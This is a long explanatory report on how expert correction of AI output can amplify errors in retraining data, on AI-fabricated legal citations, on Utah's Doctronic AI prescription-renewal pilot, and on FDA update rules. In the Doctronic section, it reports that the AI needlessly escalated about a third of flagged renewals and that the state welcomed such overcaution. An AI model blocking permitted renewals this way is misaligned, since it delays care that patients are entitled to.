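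A stricter cut-off removes only the false alarms that scored just above the old cut-off, so the errors the model was most confident about stay in the records. Random correction also removes half of those high-confidence errors.

This is a problem for routing by confidence threshold, where experts correct only the low-scoring cases. *p* is 1 for every case the system accepts by itself, so the worst case in the simulations is normal for any hospital that trains on automatically accepted codes.

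Software that searches for bad labels is a poor substitute for people who correct them. Adam and colleagues tried two methods that estimate whether each record helps or harms the model. On public data about people's incomes, both methods found randomly flipped labels better than chance, but they did poorly on errors that came from the model. On credit-risk data, neither those methods nor a third, which removed low-confidence cases, found the model's errors better than chance. A random error tends to differ from similar cases, while a model makes the same error on many similar cases, so the errors look like a real pattern.

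Dropping every case that the model had flagged worked best, although it is crude. An alternative that needs little computation, called Hausman rescaling, builds the known false alarm rate into training. If that rate is 20%, a case to which the model assigns a 10% chance of being positive is treated as having a 28% chance of a positive label (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1). Because this chance is higher, a positive label changes the model less. Rescaling helped more on the intensive-care data than on the income data.

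### When a correct warning looks like a false alarm

A model's correct predictions can also corrupt its records when people act on them. Suppose a system warns that a patient is about to deteriorate, nurses act on the warning, and the patient recovers. The record shows a warning with no emergency after it, which looks like a false alarm. This is contamination of outcomes, and Adam and colleagues exclude it from error amplification because it starts with a correct prediction.

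Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will have an emergency unless treated, and the system flags 80 of them along with 90 others. If treatment prevents 20 of those 80 emergencies, the records contain 60 correct warnings out of 170. Measured precision is then 35% instead of the true 47%. At a hospital where false alarms are also recorded as positives, the two effects may cancel out, so a steady precision figure doesn't show that the labels are correct.

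Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, warn that a hospital could abandon an effective model because of this. They propose estimating how many emergencies the model's warnings prevented and adding them back. In the example, that restores the figure to 80 out of 170. The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect, which is difficult to obtain from ordinary hospital records.

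*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulated retraining with data on 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. The *Annals of Internal Medicine* published the study in October 2023 (Mount Sinai, *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*). In the 2022 version, the mildest scenario assumed that 5% of correct warnings prevented a death. After one retraining, AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74, and the share of survivors whom the model correctly left unflagged fell from 44% to 27%.

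That loss is surprisingly large, because if 100 of 1,000 patients would die and the model flags 90 of them, preventing 5% of those deaths changes only four or five labels. Averaged over all the retrainings, the share of survivors left unflagged fell from 60% to 48% when warnings prevented 5% of the deaths, and only somewhat further, to 41%, when they prevented half. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly cleared died of neglect, which may explain part of the loss.

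One model can also distort the records used to train another. When a model helps prevent kidney injuries, it also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed, so a later model that predicts death learns from altered outcomes. Vaid and colleagues found a smaller drop in AUC in this scenario, from 0.86 to 0.83 at worst. In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) used data from King's College Hospital in London to show that existing warning systems can also distort the evaluation of new models.

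### CHARTwatch

Evidence from a working system in Toronto suggests smaller losses. Since October 2020, CHARTwatch has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital when a patient on a medical ward is at high risk of dying or needing intensive care. Unanticipated deaths on the ward fell by 26% after the hospital introduced the tool, according to *CHARTwatch reduces risk of unanticipated death by 26%* (2024). A tool that prevents deaths also changes the outcomes in the records that would be used to retrain it.

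In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed clinicians on 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts to help decide whether to retrain the model. The clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. Agreement was associated with actions such as ordering tests or starting treatment.

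The team then simulated retraining under different assumptions about how often an alert saves a patient. A rate of 10% came closest to what they had observed. Each retraining lowered CHARTwatch's AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up. If each one lowered it by 1.5%, five would lower it by about 7%. Removing patients who had an alert but no bad outcome may reduce the loss.

Colacci and colleagues seem to have presented this work only as a poster, and they simulated the losses. But they based their assumptions on real alerts, so their estimate is a better guide for this hospital than the larger losses Vaid and colleagues reported.

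### Why documents are different

A warning can prevent the emergency it predicts, which contaminates the outcomes used for retraining. Document systems mostly avoid this problem, because suggesting a diabetes code doesn't change whether the patient has diabetes, and scoring an email doesn't change whether it is responsive. Predictions that staff try to match, such as nH Predict's lengths of stay, are an exception.

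Errors amplify in fewer steps in a document system than in intensive care. A wrong code corrupts the record as soon as a coder accepts it, whereas a wrong prediction of death does so only if doctors follow it and the patient then dies.

Omissions by the system also get into the records, an effect the intensive-care simulations did not include. Suppose 100 patients have a condition, the system codes 60 of them, and coders add 20 of the 40 it missed. The records now show 80 patients with the condition, so the system's measured recall is 60 out of 80, or 75%, although its true recall is 60%. A model trained on these records would also be trained on the 20 patients still missing the code as examples of people without the condition.

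The value of *p* could be high, since the physicians in Biro's experiment missed most of the drafts with planted errors.

Direct evidence of error amplification in deployed document systems is lacking. The coding trials by Dai and colleagues and in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* did not retrain a tool on the coders' answers and test it again, so they cannot show whether errors build up.

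The closest evidence comes from the Redgrave study of legal review, in which active-learning software still ranked documents well after training on reviewers' mistakes. But those reviewers chose the labels themselves instead of confirming suggested ones, so their mistakes were less likely to match the software's own.

### What suggested labels do to people's answers

In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) measured how much suggestions influence the people who check them. They asked four medical graduates and 14 third- or fourth-year medical students to find the medical concepts in hospital notes and link each one to a standard term. The task resembles medical coding, with more than 400,000 terms to choose from.

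One group worked without suggestions, and another saw ten suggested terms for each phrase they marked. A third group saw the same lists, but the researchers had removed the right answer from some of them. Removing the right answer roughly doubled the failure rate on those phrases, from 24% in the other groups to 47% in the third.

All three groups of participants did about equally well on phrases where the original lists never contained the right answer. The people with suggestions had learned where the software was weak, and they usually searched for a better term. The suggestions did harm where people expected the software to be right. For "echo", some people settled for "ultrasonography" when a search would have found "echocardiogram".

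In another part of the study, the software filled in complete annotations before people started. Participants then accepted some phrases it had wrongly marked and added fewer of their own. Afterwards they thought they had been thorough, so asking experts whether a suggestion influenced them is not a reliable check.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how suggestions affect a model's test score. They recruited 410 online workers to label themes in conversations, mainly about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five workers labelled each passage, and a label counted if a majority chose it.

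When workers saw no suggestions, their majority vote matched 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. When they saw the suggestions, it matched 81% to 87%. GPT-4's F1 against the majority's labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its answers had not changed. Workers who saw suggestions also found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 19 of 200 passages, compared with four for those who saw none.

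Agreement between workers also became less informative. All five chose a proposed label 8% of the time when they saw no suggestions and 38% of the time when the screen highlighted it in advance. A hospital that uses agreement between coders to judge accuracy could overestimate it if all the coders saw the same suggestion.

These workers were not experts, and many of the passages had no clearly right answer. Suggestions would probably shift professional coders' answers less, and can improve their work. In *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, eight coders worked without suggestions in the first part of the study and with them in the second, and their median F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.92. Six coders improved and two got slightly worse, including the best, who fell from 0.98 to 0.95. Those small declines could be due to chance, and practice could account for some of the gains.

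Records that are more accurate on average can still be worse training data if their errors are alike. As with the legal reviewers' labels, a model can partly average out scattered mistakes but not shared ones. Coders who accept the same wrong suggestion make the same mistake, so sixty of these errors can do more damage than a hundred scattered ones.

### Keeping some labels independent

The most direct defence is blind labelling, in which experts record their own answer before they see the system's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled text in several languages, used this method with its annotators. An expert then reviewed their disagreements with the model and found several cases that the annotators had overlooked and the model had labelled correctly. The model could therefore help catch omissions without influencing the annotators' first answers.

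Labelling every document blind would use up much of the time the system saves, but labelling a small random sample blind can expose a large problem. In the coding example, if a coder judges 50 of the 170 flagged cases blind, mixed with unflagged ones so that the coder can't guess which are which, the coder should confirm about 47% of the 50, give or take 14 points. That range excludes the 74% in the records. The blind answers can also serve as a validation sample.

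Adam and colleagues suggest recording clinicians' opinions before and immediately after they see the model's prediction, for a random share of patients. The difference shows how much the model influences them. If coders first reject 100 false alarms but accept 30 of them after seeing the model's suggestion, *p* is at least 0.3 for such cases.

Hospitals can also measure a model on patients it did not affect. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) describes doing this by pausing the system for a time or by withholding it from a randomly chosen group. Ansari and colleagues point out that withholding a useful warning may put patients at risk. This is less of a problem with documents, because a coder can record an answer before seeing the model's suggestion and still check the suggestion before the bill goes out.

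An easier check, proposed by Adam and colleagues, is to compare a model's measured recall before and after deployment. A rise without any change to the model is suspicious. In the coding example, recall goes from 80% to 86%. With 1,000 cases in each period, that rise could easily be chance, but with 10,000 in each, chance would be an unlikely explanation. A change in the mix of patients could have the same effect, so a rise is only a reason to investigate.

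Blind answers are useful later only if the database identifies them. For each label, it should store what the system suggested, whether the expert saw the suggestion before answering, and the expert's first and final answers. Vaid and colleagues also want hospitals to track which predictions clinicians act on. Without such a log, a hospital that wants to remove influenced records may have to discard the records of every patient the model flagged. Giving the model the logged information as an extra input worked less well in their simulations, because the models relied on it too heavily and did worse on new patients.

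Dropping affected records is effective, but it also discards useful data. In the coding example, dropping all 170 flagged cases removes the 45 wrong labels but also 80 of the 100 correct ones. Only 20 patients with the condition remain among 830, all of whom the system had missed. Keeping the original training data reduces the effect of this loss.

If only the confirmations were dropped, every flagged case left in the new data would be a negative, and the model would learn to stop flagging such cases. A rejection is better evidence than a confirmation that someone read the case, but keeping only the rejections would make the correction one-sided. The insurers' chart reviews were also one-sided, but here only the deletions would be kept.

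A hospital where AI drafts every note can't drop the affected notes from its retraining data, because it would have no new ones left. Notes from before it adopted the AI scribe are unaffected, but they lack the new drugs and procedures that make retraining necessary. The hospital has to pay some clinicians to write notes without seeing a draft to get clean new data. At ten minutes each, 1,000 such notes would take about 170 hours, or roughly a month of one clinician's time.

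## Moving from full review to sampling in law and prescribing

Experts' time is expensive, so organisations that come to trust an AI system usually want to check less of its output. They can safely replace full review with a sample if they know how often the system is wrong and how many of its errors reviewers catch. Without those figures, a professional's signature may be the only assurance that a document is correct.

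### What a lawyer's signature achieves

Lawyers have signed and filed court documents citing cases that a language model made up. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case about an injured airline passenger, a lawyer got several such cases from ChatGPT, asked it whether they were real, and accepted its answer that they were. A colleague signed the filing. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

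In June 2025, the High Court in London dealt with two similar cases together, as *Ayinde*. In one of them, a solicitor had filed a document with 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research the client had done with AI tools. The court referred the lawyers in both cases to their regulators and warned that guidance alone would not stop the problem.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of such decisions. It leaves out mere allegations and, with a few exceptions, includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The count rose from 149 in June 2025 to 690 in December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had reached 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to the AI vendor Vaquill.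 The database therefore grew by about three cases a day in the first period and five a day in the second. The fines have clearly not ended the practice, but the rise does not necessarily mean that lawyers are getting more careless, because more people now use these tools and many of the cases involve people who represent themselves.

A sanction corrects the lawyer, but the correction doesn't reach the AI tool. The judge usually sees only the finished filing, and the company that made the tool isn't a party to the proceedings, so the same tool can invent another case for the next lawyer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which specialist legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they look up documents before answering.

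An invented case is about the easiest error for a reviewer to catch, since anyone can search for its name in a minute, and the opposing lawyer has a good reason to. If signatures don't guarantee even that check, they are weak evidence that anyone did a harder one, such as reading a real case to see whether it supports the argument. Software could look up every citation and catch the invented cases, but not the real ones that a filing misdescribes.

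The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, is more flexible about checking than these cases might suggest. Lawyers must verify the citations and analysis in anything they file in court. For other work, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. If a lawyer has checked a tool's summaries of some contracts by hand and found them accurate, the lawyer does not necessarily have to read every contract in a larger set. The opinion allows sampling but leaves each lawyer to decide how large the test must be.

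### Garfield.Law

In 2025 the SRA, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised its first purely AI-based law firm, Garfield.Law. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court, up to the point of trial. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* gives the limit as £10,000 per debt and names the founders as Philip Young, a commercial litigator, and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist. The system drafts a "polite chaser" letter for £2 and files a claim for £50, according to LawFuel's *SRA Approves UK's First AI-Only Law Firm*.

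The regulator announced two limits on the system when it authorised the firm. Garfield cannot propose case law, which the regulator considers a high-risk area for language models, and it needs the client's approval before taking each step. Scottish Legal News' *First AI-driven law firm approved by regulator* adds that named solicitors remain accountable for the firm's standards. At launch, Young was checking every output and planned to check only a sample later.

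The ban on case law is the strongest of these safeguards because it works even if nobody reads the letter. It also does little to weaken the letter, since a claim for an unpaid invoice seldom depends on precedent.

The client's approval is useful but is not expert review. A builder owed £3,000 knows whether the customer has already paid half, which a solicitor couldn't tell from the letter. But the builder probably can't tell whether the letter claims the wrong rate of interest or sets too short a deadline. When Young moves to sampling, the client will still see every document, but no qualified person will see most of the legal errors before the documents go out.

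The prices make sampling hard to avoid. If a solicitor's time costs the firm £60 an hour, a £2 letter pays for two minutes of it, before any other costs. A firm can't sell letters at that price for long if a solicitor reads each one carefully.

Small debts are a sensible place to try this. The sums are limited, and the other side can dispute a mistaken claim before a judge decides it, although some people will pay money they don't owe because they fear court. The Law Society of Ireland's *Safeguards essential in era of AI-driven law* (2025) reports that the head of the Law Society of England and Wales welcomed the authorisation but called safeguards essential. The regulator has since dealt with a second firm, LawFairy. The International Bar Association's *UK's SRA takes unprecedented approach in authorising AI-enabled law firms* discusses both LawFairy and Garfield.

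### Doctronic's three phases

Utah can temporarily waive state rules for companies that want to test AI. It has done this for Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions. The state and the company signed the waiver agreement in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The system checks a national record of dispensed drugs, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. It can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. It must refer cases to a physician if they are complex, fall outside the guidelines or contain conflicting information, such as a more recent prescription with a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can also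 ask for a physician.

The signed text, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), reduces review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
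| Three | All later ones | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus escalated cases every quarter |

The agreement requires reviews for 250 patients in total in the first phase, but press reports describe a stricter requirement. Fortune (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals *in each medication category*, and Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) repeated a similar figure from Politico. The company's drug list has at least nine categories, including eye treatments, antidepressants and blood thinners, so the reported version would require at least 2,250 reviews.

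The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before moving to the next phase. But the agreement lists only what to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, and sets no minimum rate.

In the later phases of the pilot, the agreement also allows a clinician to be the named prescriber on an AI renewal that no clinician has checked. Utah will not take action against a Doctronic clinician merely for being named, if the clinician had no direct contact with the patient. An American lawyer who signs an unchecked filing, by contrast, risks a fine. Utah's approach is more honest than pretending that the name proves review, but someone else then has to answer for mistakes.

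### The first five months

Physicians were still reviewing every renewal seven months after the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In May, Utah had published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Reviewers agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the escalations too cautious.

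A second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. In 97% of recommended renewals, at least one of the two thought that renewal was appropriate. This figure is biased in the system's favor, because the second review could only raise it. Of every 100 recommended renewals, the first physician accepted 91, and the second accepted about six of the other nine. If the second had also reviewed the 91 and questioned just 5% of them, four or five of the renewals counted as appropriate would have been in doubt.

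Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, judging each one on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a recent hospital stay, the physician might not know that a hospital doctor had stopped the drug. According to the State of Utah's slides, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is a reasonable standard for borderline decisions, but two physicians who read the same incomplete history can agree and both be wrong. The state also lists an independent evaluation as under way.

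The 99.2% agreement that Doctronic advertises is even less relevant. It is how often the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in a company study of 500 urgent-care visits. Deciding how to treat a new sore throat is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug.

About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and that Doctronic had rated the risk in disagreements as minor-to-moderate at worst. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found weaknesses, but the state thought them unlikely to harm typical users. Physicians were still approving every prescription at this stage, so the lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that the AI would be safe without their review.

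Doctronic also plans to learn from the reviews. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications after reviewers found it too cautious. The state, however, said that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Tuning the system only to reduce unnecessary escalations would be another one-sided correction. Per 100 requests, reviewers found about nine escalations unnecessary and 19 appropriate. If the system is loosened to approve the nine, it may also approve some of the 19.

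### Objections and replies

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state in April to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also objected that nobody had consulted it. State officials replied that medical professionals had vetted the plan and that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every refill. That defends phase one well, but the board objected mainly to what comes after it.

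Michelle Mello, a health law professor, criticised the pilot in a medical journal article, which Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises. She objected to the limited evidence before launch and the lack of any planned independent evaluation, and pointed out that the end of a prescription is often what brings a patient in for a check-up. The state has since answered the objection about evaluation by beginning an independent one. The agreement also requires regular visits to a clinician, which partly answers the concern about check-ups.

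Mello also noted that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreed that this was a problem. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the claim that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and lifting a damages cap that could be as low as $200. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance that covers the AI. Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided who is responsible when such a system makes a mistake.

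The state's best argument is that ordinary renewals are not very careful either. In its memorandum, the state points out that a covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill using only the pharmacy's record. Running out of medicine also harms patients. The state cites an estimate that missed medication contributes to about 125,000 American deaths a year, although faster renewals would prevent only some of these.

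But the same memorandum concedes that a full medical record matters most in long-term illness, because the right dose depends on how the patient's kidneys, blood pressure or mood have changed. It considered making access to that record, or a free telehealth visit, a condition of renewal, but recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one or the other and that it record why any refuse. This was partly because physicians were still reviewing every renewal in phase one. The rules on access to records should therefore become stricter when phase one ends and physicians no longer review every renewal.

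The memorandum made firmer recommendations about individual drugs. It proposed removing flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat, and asking patients on blood thinners about bleeding before every refill. Any worrying answer would send the case to a physician.

The American College of Physicians (2026) opposes any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence that they are safe. It argues that agreement rates alone can't show that renewals are safe, because a study must also look for clinically important problems that the system misses. It also warns of automation bias among reviewers. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, objects to companies defining their own benchmarks and launching first, and would prefer a national system for licensing clinical AI. There is little sign of one, and *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports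 that the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah.

Utah extended the approach in October 2026, when it approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI writes *first* prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The state announced other new pilots and outside evaluators at the same time (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

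### What 250 clean cases can show

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

For 250 cases, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/250, or 1.2%. The true rate could be zero, but at 1.2% a system would make 1,200 mistakes in 100,000 renewals. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

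A single error in 250 cases raises the limit to about 1.9%. In about 3% of Doctronic's recommended renewals, neither physician found the renewal appropriate on the information available. Not all of those renewals would have harmed anyone, so the people running a pilot need to define what counts as an error before they start counting.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share *r*, the limit becomes 3/(*n* × *r*). The physicians who reviewed AI-drafted patient messages caught about a third of the faulty ones, which would triple every figure:

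| Cases with no error found | Limit if reviewers catch every error | Limit if they catch a third |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 10% | 30% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.72% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The first row shows why it matters whether the 250 cases are per drug category or in total. If they are split evenly across nine categories, each has about 28 cases. That is too few to rule out a 10% error rate for blood thinners, even with reviewers who catch every error. Less common drugs would have fewer cases than an even split gives them.

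For some errors, such as the hospital stay that the AI never asked about, *r* may be close to zero. No number of clean cases can show that such errors are rare, so some reviewers would have to phone the patient or read the full medical record.

### When past cases stop counting

A run of cases that needed no correction is evidence only about similar cases. The first people to use a chatbot for prescriptions may be younger or healthier than later ones. Renewals also get riskier with time, because a patient's first may come soon after a doctor's visit, while the third relies on an examination that is months older. A sample from the opening weeks will contain few third renewals.

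The cases may not be independent either. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, says many patients come back for second and third prescriptions. If the AI misunderstands one patient's kidney disease, it may make the same mistake with all three drugs. A reviewer also learns less from three clean renewals for one healthy patient than from three for different people, so renewals for 250 different patients are better evidence than 250 renewals that include repeat patients.

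Updating the model also weakens the earlier evidence. If Doctronic loosens its settings after 250 clean cases, those cases only show how the system performed under the old settings. Mello warns that vendors may be able to significantly change a tool after its adoption without the scrutiny it first received. Rules on approving updates can require a new test, but they only work if the company treats a changed prompt, threshold or drug list as an update.

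A physician who checks 5% of renewals after the AI has issued them cannot stop errors in the other 95%, and may not reach the sampled patients before they take the drug. Unlike full review, sampling therefore serves mainly to detect that something has gone wrong, and a fixed percentage may be too small for that. If Doctronic issues 1,000 renewals in a month and 1% are wrong, a 5% sample contains 50 renewals and has a 60% chance of including none of the ten errors. If physicians catch only a third of the errors they read, the chance of finding none is about 85%. A minimum number of cases for each drug category would work better than a percentage.

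### Going back to full review

Utah can change or cancel the pilot at any time, but the agreement has no step that sends the system from sampling back to full review. A good plan would set the conditions for this in advance, because a company that has already cut its reviewers' hours will be reluctant to decide that it needs them again. Several events should be enough:

- A reviewer, pharmacist or patient reports a serious error. The affected drug category should return to full review until the company finds the cause.
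- The upper limit on the error rate, calculated from recent samples, rises above a level that the regulator has chosen for that category.
- The company changes the model, its instructions, its escalation threshold or the list of drugs.
- The patients change, for example because an insurer starts sending all its older members to the service.
- Reviewers start to miss errors that the company has planted among their cases to test them.

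Planting errors, the last of these, is the least common and probably the most useful, because it gives a direct estimate of *r*. If physicians catch 18 of 30 planted errors, *r* is about 0.6, and the limit from 250 clean cases is 2% instead of 1.2%.

Garfield could use the same conditions. Young could put letters with a wrong interest rate into the sample that a solicitor checks, and return to reading every letter when the model changes or the firm takes on a new kind of claim. Legal Futures reports that the firm is considering housing disrepair next. Hundreds of error-free debt letters would be weak evidence that the system can describe a tenant's damp walls correctly.

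Full review works as a fallback only if there are enough experts to do it. At five minutes a case, one physician can check about 100 renewals in a working day. A service that issues 2,000 a day would need 20 physicians at short notice. If it doesn't have them on call, it should stop issuing renewals until they are available.

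## What US and EU rules require of systems that learn after release

Utah's agreement with Doctronic covers a single company. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act set more general rules on updates. The FDA can approve an update before the manufacturer has made it. The AI Act focuses more on the people who oversee a system. Neither requires those people to catch a minimum share of errors, and many of the document tools in hospitals and law firms fall outside both.

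### Approving an update in advance

A manufacturer must normally go back to the FDA before it makes any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That is slow for a model that could be ready to retrain every month. Since December 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without asking again. The FDA explained what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the FDA's August 2025 reissue has the same three parts:

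- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should reach. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and combined with the others.

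An approved plan has legal force, although the guidance itself is only advice. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device is generally considered "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it. The international regulators' forum, IMDRF (2026), describes the same kind of plan and also limits it to changes within the device's original purpose.

### One update, from corrections to release

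In a hypothetical example, a device reads chest X-rays and drafts the findings for a radiologist to correct and sign. It detects 85% of collapsed lungs and wrongly flags 10% of the X-rays that don't show one. The manufacturer wants to retrain it on the radiologists' corrections.

The description of modifications lists one change, retraining on more X-rays of the same kind to find more collapsed lungs. To pass, the new version needs a 95% confidence interval for recall that lies entirely above 85%, and one for false alarms that lies entirely below 13%. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the extra collapsed lungs found against the extra false alarms, and considers whether retraining could make the device worse for some patients, such as children.

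Under the protocol, the team trains on 20,000 corrected reports from 12 hospitals. It leaves out ungrounded edits, such as a finding that the radiologist took from an older scan. It tests the new version on 2,000 X-rays from four other hospitals, because the FDA wants test data that developers cannot see and that generally come from different sites. Three radiologists label each test X-ray without seeing the draft, and by majority vote they find 400 collapsed lungs.

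The new version finds 364 of the 400 (91%, interval about 88% to 94%) and raises 176 false alarms on the other 1,600 X-rays (11%, interval about 9.5% to 12.5%). It passes, so the manufacturer releases it, updates the labelling, tells hospitals what changed and monitors the results.

The outcome depends heavily on who labels the test X-rays. The original version found 340 of the 400 collapsed lungs and missed 60. If the radiologists who signed its drafts had added only 20 of the missed cases, the signed reports would list 360. Had the manufacturer used those reports as the labels instead, the original version's measured recall would have been 340 out of 360, or 94%, and it would have passed the recall test without any retraining.

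An appendix to the FDA's 2024 guidance lists dozens of example questions for manufacturers to consider. One is whether errors in the reference labels are independent of the device's own errors or "positively correlated" with them. Anyone who trains a model on expert corrections should have to answer that question, but the FDA doesn't expect every manufacturer to cover all the examples. Other questions cover how many clinicians set the labels, what information they had and how they settled disagreements.

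The FDA also asks how manufacturers will avoid bias when they use the same test data repeatedly. In the X-ray example, a new version that is no better than the old one has about a 2.5% chance of passing the recall test by luck. If the manufacturer tried 12 such versions in a year, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about one in four.

### Which updates need a new submission

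An approved plan covers only the changes listed in it, made in the way it describes. For the X-ray device, the rules would work roughly like this:

| Change | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| Retrains on more corrections, follows the protocol and passes | Document the change and release it |
| Follows the protocol but fails the test | Record the failure and keep the old version |
| Tests on 500 X-rays when the plan specified 2,000 | Probably make a new submission |
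| Finds that the new version can predict a collapse a day ahead, and wants to advertise this | Make a new submission |
| Wants to lower a pass mark in the plan | Generally make a new submission |

The fourth row resembles one of the FDA's own examples, a patient monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. After retraining, the monitor can also predict instability. The manufacturer had planned only to improve the existing alarm, so it must make a new submission before claiming that the monitor predicts instability.

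A plan can also cover a device that updates itself without anyone approving each version, or one that adapts differently to each hospital. The FDA will consider such plans but regards them as more complex, and suggests that manufacturers limit what the device can change automatically. It is unclear whether any authorised device keeps learning in use. The guidance names none, and all its worked examples are hypothetical. Continuous learning is hard to fit into such a plan, since a device that changes every day has no fixed version to test before release. A device that adapts to one hospital could learn that hospital's coding or reporting habits, good or bad.

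### The exemption for software that a clinician can check

Much clinical software needs no plan because American law does not count it as a device. The FDA's latest guidance on this exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026. Software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works from medical information, such as patient records, single test results and clinical guidelines.
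3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by explaining in plain language what the software is for, how it works, which data it uses and how well it performed in studies. The software should also show relevant gaps in each patient's data, such as a missing test result.

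Two of the FDA's examples show that this information can determine whether a tool counts as a device. Both tools rank drugs for a patient by searching a database of clinical studies. The cancer tool is exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression tool does neither, so it is a device.

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA adds that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

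The exemption depends on whether a clinician could check the software's reasoning, and does not require evidence that clinicians do. The physicians in Biro's experiment could check each draft against the patient's message, but they missed most of the flawed drafts. The rule on urgency has a similar weakness because it depends on what the developer intends the software for. A parent may use a tool intended for routine patient messages to describe a child who needs urgent care.

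Developers of exempt software can also retrain it on clinicians' edits as often as they like without a change control plan. The FDA therefore has the least control over how exempt software learns from corrections, even though this is the software it relies on clinicians most to correct.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. It distinguishes the provider, usually the company that develops the system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

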